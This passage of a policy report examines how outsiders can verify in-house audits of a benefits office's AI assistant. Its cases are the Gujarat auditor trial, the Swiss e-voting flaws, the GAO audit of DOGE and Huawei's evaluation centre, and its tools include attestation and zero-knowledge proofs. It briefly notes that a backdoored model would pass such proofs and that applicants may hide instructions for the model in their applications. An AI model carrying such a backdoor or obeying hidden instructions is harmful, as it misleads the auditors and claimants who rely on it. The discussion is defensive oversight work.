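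An external auditor with less access can therefore provide better evidence than an in-house team. If an outsider without the code would find half of the serious flaws and report every one, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw to about 18%, slightly better than the in-house team's 20%. A clean in-house report is more reassuring only if the team reports more than five-eighths of what it finds (0.5/0.8). Clean reports from both would lower the chance to about 11% if the two audits missed flaws independently, but in practice both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones.

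The calculation so far assumes that nobody repairs the unreported flaws. If the office quietly repaired all of them, only the 60 missed flaws would remain among the 880 systems with clean reports, or about 7%. A secretive office might therefore be running a safe system, but the public would have to take that on trust.

Outsiders can learn a little from a series of reports. If the figures above are right and every finding is reported, 24% of reports should include a serious flaw, and the chance of ten clean reports in a row is only about 6%. If half of the findings go unreported, that chance rises to about 28%. A long run of clean reports is therefore some evidence that findings are going unreported, but it could also mean that the office builds better systems than the 30% figure implies.

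### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

No experiment has measured how many findings are left out of in-house audits of public AI systems. The best evidence on how an auditor's independence affects the report comes from audits of factory pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year randomised trial they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

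Gujarat's most polluting factories have to submit a yearly audit. For many of them, private firms do the work, visiting in three seasons of the year to measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to be recertified every two years, limited them to 15 factories a year, and allowed them to lose their licence for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A trial of 473 factories gave about half of them, picked at random, a different arrangement.

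| | Usual system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

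Under the usual system the audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust in the air, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit, while repeat measurements found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The low price of audits helps explain the false reports. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged 24,000 had probably skipped some measurements.

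Auditors in the trial system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful in the trial system, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest auditors. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, responded by polluting less. Some false reporting continued, and because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each part contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

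The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, so the trial is most relevant to a hired firm that the benefits office chooses and pays, which is external but not necessarily independent. An in-house auditor doesn't have to win next year's contract, but works for only one institution and can't easily leave.

The repeat measurements probably transfer best. If an auditor falsifies five readings and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is a 67% chance that at least one is rechecked (1 − 0.8^5). In one respect, software is easier to recheck than a chimney's emissions, which change from day to day. A stored version of a program stays the same, so a second auditor should find the same password in the same place. But the colleges could repeat the readings only because they could enter the factories. If outsiders may not see the benefits office's code, they cannot recheck the findings that depend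 on it.

Honest reports also changed what the factories did because the regulator punished offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once. A benefits office that faces no penalty when an audit finds problems has less reason to act on an accurate report.

### Swiss Post's e-voting code

In 2019 outside researchers tested earlier reviewers' work on a new online voting system from Swiss Post, the national postal company. They could not have done this if the code had been secret. Scytl supplied the software, which involved no AI. Its main safeguard was a set of mathematical proofs that election officials could use to check that nobody had altered the votes, much as they might recount paper ballots.

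Swiss law required the company to publish the source code, which it did on 7 February 2019. The code had already been certified by then, according to Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*. The authorities had also ordered a public intrusion test, in which more than 3,000 people tried to break into the system over four weeks. None of them hacked the electronic ballot box, but people who read the published code found critical errors, as Swiss Post (2019) acknowledged.

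The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) announced the first of these flaws on 12 March. The e-voting system could not produce conclusive proof that the votes were intact, so it did not meet the legal requirements. The Chancellery, which oversees e-voting, said it would review its own certification procedure.

In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues found several ways to make a false proof that passed the official check although someone had altered the votes. In one, the voter's device had to show that it was following the rules by answering a challenge calculated from its own earlier statements. The program left some of those statements out of the calculation, so a dishonest device could choose them afterwards to fit the challenge, submit a nonsense vote and still show the voter the expected confirmation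 code.

A separate report on the system's security described one of the proofs correctly, but the program used a different version. A reviewer who read only the report would have approved a method that the system didn't use.

Swiss Post disclosed that someone had already identified the first error in 2017, but that Scytl had not corrected it fully. Nobody noticed the incomplete correction for more than a year. Scytl corrected the error at once after the outsiders reported it. Publicity therefore led to a faster correction than the private finding had, although in-house teams are supposed to be good at getting things fixed.

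Swiss Post pointed out that an attacker would have needed control of its secure infrastructure and help from several insiders. These requirements made an attack less likely, but they don't make the error minor, because the proofs were meant to protect the vote from corrupt insiders as well as outsiders.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* explains that one of the flaws also affected the older version, which four cantons had been using since 2016, so that version was unavailable for the vote on 19 May. The Chancellery then commissioned three independent reviews, one of them by two of the researchers who had found the flaws. Haines and colleagues also found that one of the weaknesses in the Swiss code was present in a system used for a state election in New South Wales, Australia.

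E-voting systems are unusual because they attract some of the world's best cryptographers and come with precise mathematical guarantees that those cryptographers can disprove. A regional benefits assistant has no such guarantees, and far fewer people would read its code. The e-voting case is also famous because outsiders found an error, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would find one. It does show that a critical error can remain despite a certificate, an earlier private finding and 3,000 attackers.

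Swiss Post initially let people read the code under an agreement that barred them from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. An institution that offers controlled access on such terms can delay publication by continuing the correspondence, since each new message can push the date back. Haines and colleagues avoided the agreement by using copies circulating online, and then arranged a publication date with the authorities.

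### When agencies refuse the state auditor

Even an auditor with legal powers can fail to get the evidence. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In January 2025, an executive order directed agencies to give the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body created to modernise federal technology, full access to their unclassified systems. Members of Congress asked GAO whether the agencies had protected the data in those systems.

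GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, covers six agencies and reaches few conclusions. Four of the agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some containing personal data, but did not give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer the question about access.

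GAO asked for ordinary security records, such as who had completed training, not for source code or anything specific to AI. The summary page of GAO's *DOGE* gives examples of the agencies' responses. The Department of Education sent copies of its IT rules signed by five of the six team members, and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth. The Securities and Exchange Commission showed that one team member had gone through a background check in 2017, but did not confirm that the result was favourable.

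The agencies' reasons for withholding records from GAO resemble those an institution might give for withholding code. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO had authority for the audit, because the request came from the senior opposition member of a congressional committee. GAO replied that the law gave it a right to the records, that these and other agencies had routinely provided such information before, and that it had to keep the information as confidential as the agencies did, but it still didn't get all the information.

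In a separate review of DOGE staff's ethics training and financial disclosures, GAO also found that ten agencies had supplied information late or not at all. The Daily Herald quotes an email in which a lawyer at the health department told GAO that the department's position had not changed and that it wanted to "close out the engagement".

Two other audits show what GAO can establish when agencies provide proper records. At the Treasury bureau that runs federal payments, GAO compared DOGE's access with 14 security controls and found specific weaknesses, including a failure to block unencrypted payment information from leaving the bureau. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO examined access request forms and interviewed staff, and found no evidence that the DOGE team had entered any of the systems during the period under review. The six agencies in the September report may have protected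 their data just as well, but they withheld the evidence that could have shown it.

An agency's refusal to produce its records should probably make outsiders more suspicious, since an agency with good records has a reason to produce them. The refusal doesn't prove there is a problem, because lawyers often advise silence during a lawsuit whatever the facts are.

The audit also shows how slow external review can be. An in-house team could have checked the signed forms in a day, whereas GAO worked on the audit from March 2025 to September 2026. The temporary DOGE organisation reached its scheduled end on 4 July, before the audit was finished. The Treasury bureau received its six recommendations in April and had carried out none of them by September.

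### Reporting lines and inspectors general

The easiest way to make an in-house audit more believable is to change who receives the findings. The benefits office's internal audit unit already reports to the board, but the board, like the managers, may want good news. If the unit also sends the full report to the state audit office before any manager can edit it, leaving a finding out of the public summary becomes risky because the state audit office could notice.

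In the invented example, better reporting helps more than better testing. Raising the share of findings that are reported from 50% to 90% cuts the chance of a flaw after a clean report from 20% to about 11%. If half the findings still go unreported, raising the auditors' chance of finding a flaw from 80% to 95% cuts it only to about 18%. But separate reporting lines can't help with flaws the team never finds.

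US federal agencies have inspectors general, who work inside an agency with their own staff and also report to Congress. They know much of what an in-house team knows but are better protected from the managers they audit, and they already evaluate the agencies' security programmes under FISMA. But the president or the head of the agency can dismiss them. Dividing the work between two oversight bodies can also leave a gap. GAO's finding about the labor board covers only 16 April to 25 July 2025, because the board's inspector general was investigating the earlier period and GAO did not want to overlap.

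A regional benefits office is too small to have its own inspector general. Several offices could share one, who would then see whether the same contractor had left the same flaw in all of them.

### Central review

If a central government team reviewed in-house audits, the office would neither choose nor pay its reviewers, as in the Gujarat trial. The team could also repeat some audits, as the trial repeated some measurements. Full audits take the institution with ten AI systems an estimated 250 person-days a year. Repeating a random fifth of that work would take about 50 person-days, and the auditors wouldn't know in advance which audits would be repeated. This would catch both suppressed and missed findings, as long as the central team had different skills from the in-house auditors.

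Switzerland now uses a form of central review. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Fontes, June 2025) assessed for the Federal Chancellery how far Swiss Post's software development process met the legal requirements. The Chancellery, not Swiss Post, commissions such examinations, so the company can't choose a lenient reviewer.

Central reviewers belong to the government, and a minister embarrassed by one office's AI system may have influence over both the office and the reviewers. In the BOSCO case, the Spanish judges wanted supervision independent of the administration. A central team also needs a way to respond when an office refuses to hand over records, or it will end up in the same position as GAO. One option is to treat every missing record as a failed check and to withdraw permission to run the system if the record doesn't arrive by a deadline. This would put the burden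 on the office that holds the evidence.

### Accredited auditors with independent funding

A more ambitious proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), asks the US government to set up a body that would accredit AI auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits, so that audited organisations couldn't pick their own. It overstates the problem in claiming that AI safety still rests entirely on evaluations by companies or by firms they select, since government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. But the worry about companies choosing their own auditors is justified, as the Gujarat case shows.

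The clearinghouse resembles the Gujarat system in its central funding and assignment of auditors. To copy the rest of the trial, it would also need to recheck some of their work and reward accuracy. Accreditation alone achieved little in Gujarat, where auditors with the required degrees and licences still reported false readings.

The fee scheme would be voluntary, so the organisations with the most to hide could opt out. The proposal is also designed for companies that develop models. For public bodies, a legislature could pay into a common fund and make participation compulsory. The benefits office would then have no say over which accredited firm examined its assistant, and the firm would lose nothing by reporting a flaw.

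Assigned auditors need evidence as much as GAO does. *Outsider Oversight* compares audit schemes in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and finds that all of them give auditors some access to confidential information, such as a right to enter a site or read the accounts. External auditors of AI have had much more trouble getting such access. If a clearinghouse could assign an auditor but not require the office to show the code, it would solve the problem of who pays the auditor, but the office could still refuse access.

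In the United States, it is also difficult to keep the body in charge independent. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The Federation of American Scientists sees this as a reason to rely on private auditors under federal oversight. But a president who can replace the overseers could still influence which auditors they accredit.

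Caputo would have judges give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Each agency would keep a file on the tool's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to the model would require a new legal process. Agencies would have a practical reason to audit well, because their decisions would be easier to defend on appeal. The proposal would work only if someone independent could check the audits. Otherwise, a court might defer to a clean report from an agency that had left out half of its findings.

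## Ways to let outsiders check a system without publishing its code

Outsiders can check an in-house audit even if the code stays secret. The benefits office could show its program to one outside auditor, let an outsider repeat some of the tests, or release technical evidence that contains no code. Each option addresses a different doubt, and some don't address the most important ones.

### Letting an auditor read the code

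Under a confidentiality agreement, the office gives a named expert the program, its history and the in-house team's evidence file, much as the Spanish court suggested for BOSCO. If the expert can also query a test copy of the assistant, they can look for any flaw, including ones the team never considered. The office pays for several weeks of the expert's time and some legal work. The public sees only the verdict and has to trust the expert.

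A badly written agreement can suppress the expert's verdict. Swiss Post's terms could have done this, because they let further correspondence postpone publication. The office should set a date, perhaps 90 days after it receives the report, when the expert may publish the conclusions and a list of anything the office refused to show. The office could ask the expert to remove details that would help an attacker, but not to change the conclusions.

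If the office worries about leaks, it can set up a supervised reading room. The expert reads the code on the office's own machine, which has no internet connection, and takes away only notes that staff have checked. This protects the code better but makes the review slower. The expert can use only the scanning tools that the office installs, and any AI model would have to run on the disconnected machine. The staff in the room can also see which files interest the expert, so they should have no way to alter the code or the logs during the review.

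### Repeating tests, publishing a summary and paying for reports

An outside auditor can check the in-house team's results without reading the whole program. After the team closes its evidence file, the auditor picks some of the recorded tests at random and repeats them on the test copy. If a test involves the code, as the search for old passwords does, a staff member can run it while the auditor watches.

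Suppose the file records 200 tests and the auditor picks 40 at random to repeat. If the team misreported ten of the 200, the auditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If it misreported only one, the chance is 20%. The auditor should therefore repeat every test of a serious risk and sample only from the rest. For the letter tests, the auditor has to compare success rates instead of single drafts, and do so before the supplier withdraws the model version. Repeating tests can't reveal a flaw that the team never tested for.

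Anyone can read a published summary with redactions, and preparing it takes only a few days of editing. Readers can see what the office claims and later compare it with events. The office could hide an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous, so an outside auditor could read both versions and confirm that each redaction hides only details an attacker could use. For example, the summary could report that one high-rated finding has been open for 140 days, which is very informative for claimants but of little use to attackers.

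The office can also offer rewards for reported vulnerabilities. Outsiders attack a test copy of the system that contains only invented claimants, under rules on what they may do, and the office pays for each confirmed vulnerability according to its severity. A year without reports is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because perhaps nobody looked.

The office pays only for results, but its staff have to sort the reports, and AI tools make it easy to send plausible false ones. A reward of 5,000 euros wouldn't tempt a fraud ring that could make 150,000 euros from 50 false claims, but it might attract an honest tester who would otherwise have no reason to look at a regional benefits office. Testers who can only send letters still won't find the old password in the code's history. If the rules permanently forbid testers from publishing what they found, the office is also paying them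 to keep it secret.

### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The best-documented example of controlled access to source code comes from British telecoms. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Its staff examined Huawei equipment for phone and broadband networks and reported what they found to the government, the network operators and Huawei.

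Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the government vetted its staff of about 40 to the level it requires of intelligence officers, which typically took six months. In 2018 the centre moved into a new building in Banbury. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that British security teams had found the building sufficiently secure, and that Huawei had accredited it to hold all of its source code. Given that precedent, a benefits office would have trouble arguing that no room is safe enough for its own program.

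The centre's experience also shows a practical drawback of reading rooms, which is that the work depends on access to the building. Staff could do the core work only on site, and pandemic restrictions limited how many could enter. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), they completed 24 product evaluations in 2020, down from 42 the year before.

An **oversight board** had supervised the centre since 2014 and reported each year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Each year the board had the accounting firm Ernst & Young audit whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors looked at matters such as money, hiring and reporting, while the NCSC judged the technical work.

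These audits found small but relevant problems. For 2019 they recorded three reports that had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned low-impact issues, and the centre changed its system to prevent a repeat. In 2020 the hardware arrived late for six of nine requests. The board also complained that a contractual matter, linked to uncertainty about a new telecoms law, had limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. A benefits office that grants access to its code could weaken an audit in the same ways without refusing anything.

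In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. Many of the vulnerabilities were basic, such as default passwords. In 2019 it found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that switched off other defences. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* concluded that the board could give only "limited assurance" that the long-term risks were manageable. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference.

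All board members, including the Huawei executive, agreed to that text, and the board decided that the report needed no confidential annex. The report describes the kinds of flaws and the state of the repairs without printing Huawei's code or instructions for an attack. A benefits office could publish a similar summary.

Inspection had less effect on Huawei's engineering as a whole. In 2020 the company fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported, but the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products.

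### When the inspected code and the installed product don't match

The centre's staff read source code, but a network runs a binary, the machine-readable program that a compiler produces from that code. If Huawei had installed a binary made from different code, the operators would have learned little about their networks from even a perfect review. The centre therefore tried to build each product itself and compare the result with Huawei's version, a test it called binary equivalence.

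The centre's first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei promised the full code in 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The centre then matched one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on software versions their networks couldn't support.

In 2018, staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) traced the mismatches between builds to Huawei's build process. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some compilers could produce different output from the same code, and components with the same version number had different contents. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds, but the HCSEC Oversight Board called this a "bespoke project" because Huawei's normal process still didn't produce matching builds.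 The total was still eight in the next year's report.

A match proves only that the reviewers read the right code, but every other finding from the code depends on that match. The HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that a match gives no assurance about the code's quality or security.

### Linking the reviewed code to the running service

The benefits office has a much smaller program than Huawei, and three technical tools can connect the auditor's copy to the running service.

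A **cryptographic hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. One common method, SHA-256, produces a hash usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the office publishes the hash of the reviewed code, a judge who later receives a copy can confirm that it is the version the auditor read.

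The hash of a large program reveals practically nothing about its contents, but a short setting is easier to guess from its hash. If the office published the hash of a secret rent threshold between 500 and 1,500 euros, a fraud ring could hash all 1,001 whole numbers in that range and find the match almost at once. The office can prevent this by adding a long random value to the setting before hashing it, and showing that value only to the auditor. Cryptographers call the result a commitment, because it fixes the setting without revealing it.

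A **reproducible build** lets anyone who compiles the same source code get exactly the same program. The contractor has to specify the exact version of every tool and library and remove details that vary, such as the build date. The auditor then builds the program and compares its hash with the installed program's hash.

**Hardware attestation** connects that program to a running server. It uses a processor with a protected area that even the server's administrator can't normally read or change. The check has four steps:

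1. The auditor sends the server a new random number.
2. The processor calculates the hash of the program loaded in the protected area.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they built.

The random number prevents the office from replaying an old answer. In the benefits office, the tools would apply as follows.

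| Part | Hash | Reproducible build | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's program | Fixes the version that the auditor reviewed | Shows that this code produces the installed program | Shows that the server loaded this program |
| Standing instructions and other settings | Fixes them, with a random value added to short ones | Doesn't apply | Covers them only if they are part of the measured package, or if the measured program checks their hashes |
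| Model weights | Fixes the version that the auditor tested | Doesn't apply, because weights come from training | Possible only if the supplier's own servers provide it |

If the processor measures only the program, editing the standing instructions doesn't change the hash. The program should therefore refuse instructions whose hash hasn't been approved, or record a new hash after each edit. It could also record the hashes of the guidance documents used for each draft.

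The supplier controls the evidence about the weights, so if it won't attest its servers, the auditor can confirm what the office's program sends to the supplier but not which model responds.

Attestation of one server doesn't rule out that another, such as the forgotten pilot copy, also has access to case files. The office could prevent this by having the case-file database release files only to servers whose attestation shows an approved hash, which would cut off the old pilot.

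Researchers have proposed attestation for similar audits. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety tests inside protected hardware, so that outsiders can confirm which model the auditors tested and that nobody changed the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends this to grant applications, which are similar to the benefits office's case. Applicants write the input and may hide instructions in it, and a rejected applicant or an appeals board may need the evidence. Attestation could show a rejected applicant which program and model handled the application, but not that the model had ignored instructions hidden in another application.

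All of this depends on the hardware. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that the declared protection of the H100, a widely used AI chip, doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. The office's auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the server.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Suppose a supplier wants to prove that a particular model wrote a particular draft. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, so it can't switch models later. It then runs the model and records the calculation as a huge table of whole numbers linked by simple equations.

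An auditor who checked every equation would have to repeat the whole calculation and would see the weights. The supplier instead encodes the table as polynomials, and the auditor checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is about a million (2^20) and the auditor picks one of 2^124 possible points, a false calculation passes a single check with a probability of at most

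2^20 / 2^124 = 2^−104

Further random values hide the weights from the auditor.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an auditing system that uses this method. A company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then names a calculation to run on the data or the model, and the company publishes the answer with a proof.

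One test used ZkAudit to check whether a film recommender was pushing an item down its rankings. Estimating the item's rank to within five percentage points cost $0.42, and to within one point $10.59, because five times the precision took about 25 times as many samples. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data, because a company that trained on such data could still produce a valid proof that it had done so.

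ZkAudit worked on small recommenders and image classifiers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moved to language models by leaving the training out of the proof. The company commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the company can't adjust the model to pass them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the calculations of a much larger model on a single graphics processor. It also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for a model with 400.7 billion parameters. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

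| System | Largest model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | A few million parameters | Up to 328 seconds for one training step on one image | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, added up from separately measured operations | Yes, by design |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, at a cost of 6.4 cents | No |
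| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* said that such proofs required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. The November results have made that judgement out of date. The benefits office could use such proofs to check whether the supplier still runs the model its auditors tested, which the auditors can't establish alone. If the supplier committed to its weights during the audit, it could later prove that a disputed draft came from the same weights.

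About 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, and its optional check of a whole reply is less strict. Sable also requires the supplier to run a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On one set of texts, that version's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The auditors would have to test the whole-number version, because results from the original might not apply to it.

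Proofs are still too slow to run on every draft. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites reported slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times in other systems. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only some of a model's layers, and includes a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If a supplier has altered one of a model's 80 layers, a proof covering eight random layers has a 10% chance of exposing the change. The chance rises to 99% over 44 drafts if the layers are sampled independently for each one.

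*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand, and sampling or trusted hardware for a constant stream of requests. The office could therefore use attestation from trusted hardware for daily work and ask for a full proof when a claimant disputes a decision.

### Why a proof can't replace a search for vulnerabilities

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a question that someone has already written down as an exact calculation, such as whether particular weights produced a particular draft. It can't establish whether a system has any vulnerabilities, because nobody can list in advance every way the system might fail.

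Suppose the office switched to a public model and proved all 300 of its letter tests with Sable. If each test used 4,096 tokens, the proofs would take about 7.7 hours on one processor and cost about $19. The auditor would know that the committed model had produced the 300 clean drafts. But the tests would be no better evidence than before of what a determined attacker could do. A model with a backdoor would also pass, because the proof only confirms that the model calculated its answers correctly.

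These proofs also cover only the model, not the contractor's program. In principle, the contractor could prove that every recorded search had used the caseworker's own access rights, but someone would first have to think of that rule. An auditor who reads the code may notice that the program doesn't check access rights while looking for something else.

Proving a model's whole history is further from practical use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proving training as substantially harder than proving a model's answers. Liang and colleagues warn that even a valid certificate about a finished model covers only one specific property and does not guarantee that the model is safe overall.

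The benefits office could sensibly start with a reading-room review by an auditor it didn't choose, with published hashes and an honest summary. None of these needs special hardware or the supplier's help. The office can then use the other arrangements to address the remaining doubts.

| Arrangement | Doubt it addresses | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Review under a confidentiality agreement | The in-house team may have missed or hidden flaws in the code | The code, from everyone except the named expert |
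| Supervised reading room | The same, with less risk of a leak | The code, which never leaves the building |
| Repeating a sample of tests | The team may have misreported its results | Most or all of the code |
| Published summary with redactions | The public may not know what the team found or left untested | The code and the details of each attack |
| Rewards for reported vulnerabilities | Outsiders may know of flaws but have no reason to report them | The code, unless the office shows it to selected testers |
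| Published hash | The office may later present a different version as the reviewed one | The contents, if short settings include a random value |
| Reproducible build | The installed program may come from different code | The code, from everyone except the auditor who builds it |
| Hardware attestation | The server may be running a different program | The code, the settings and possibly the weights |
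| Zero-knowledge proof | The supplier may have switched models or misreported a specified result | The weights, if the system hides them |
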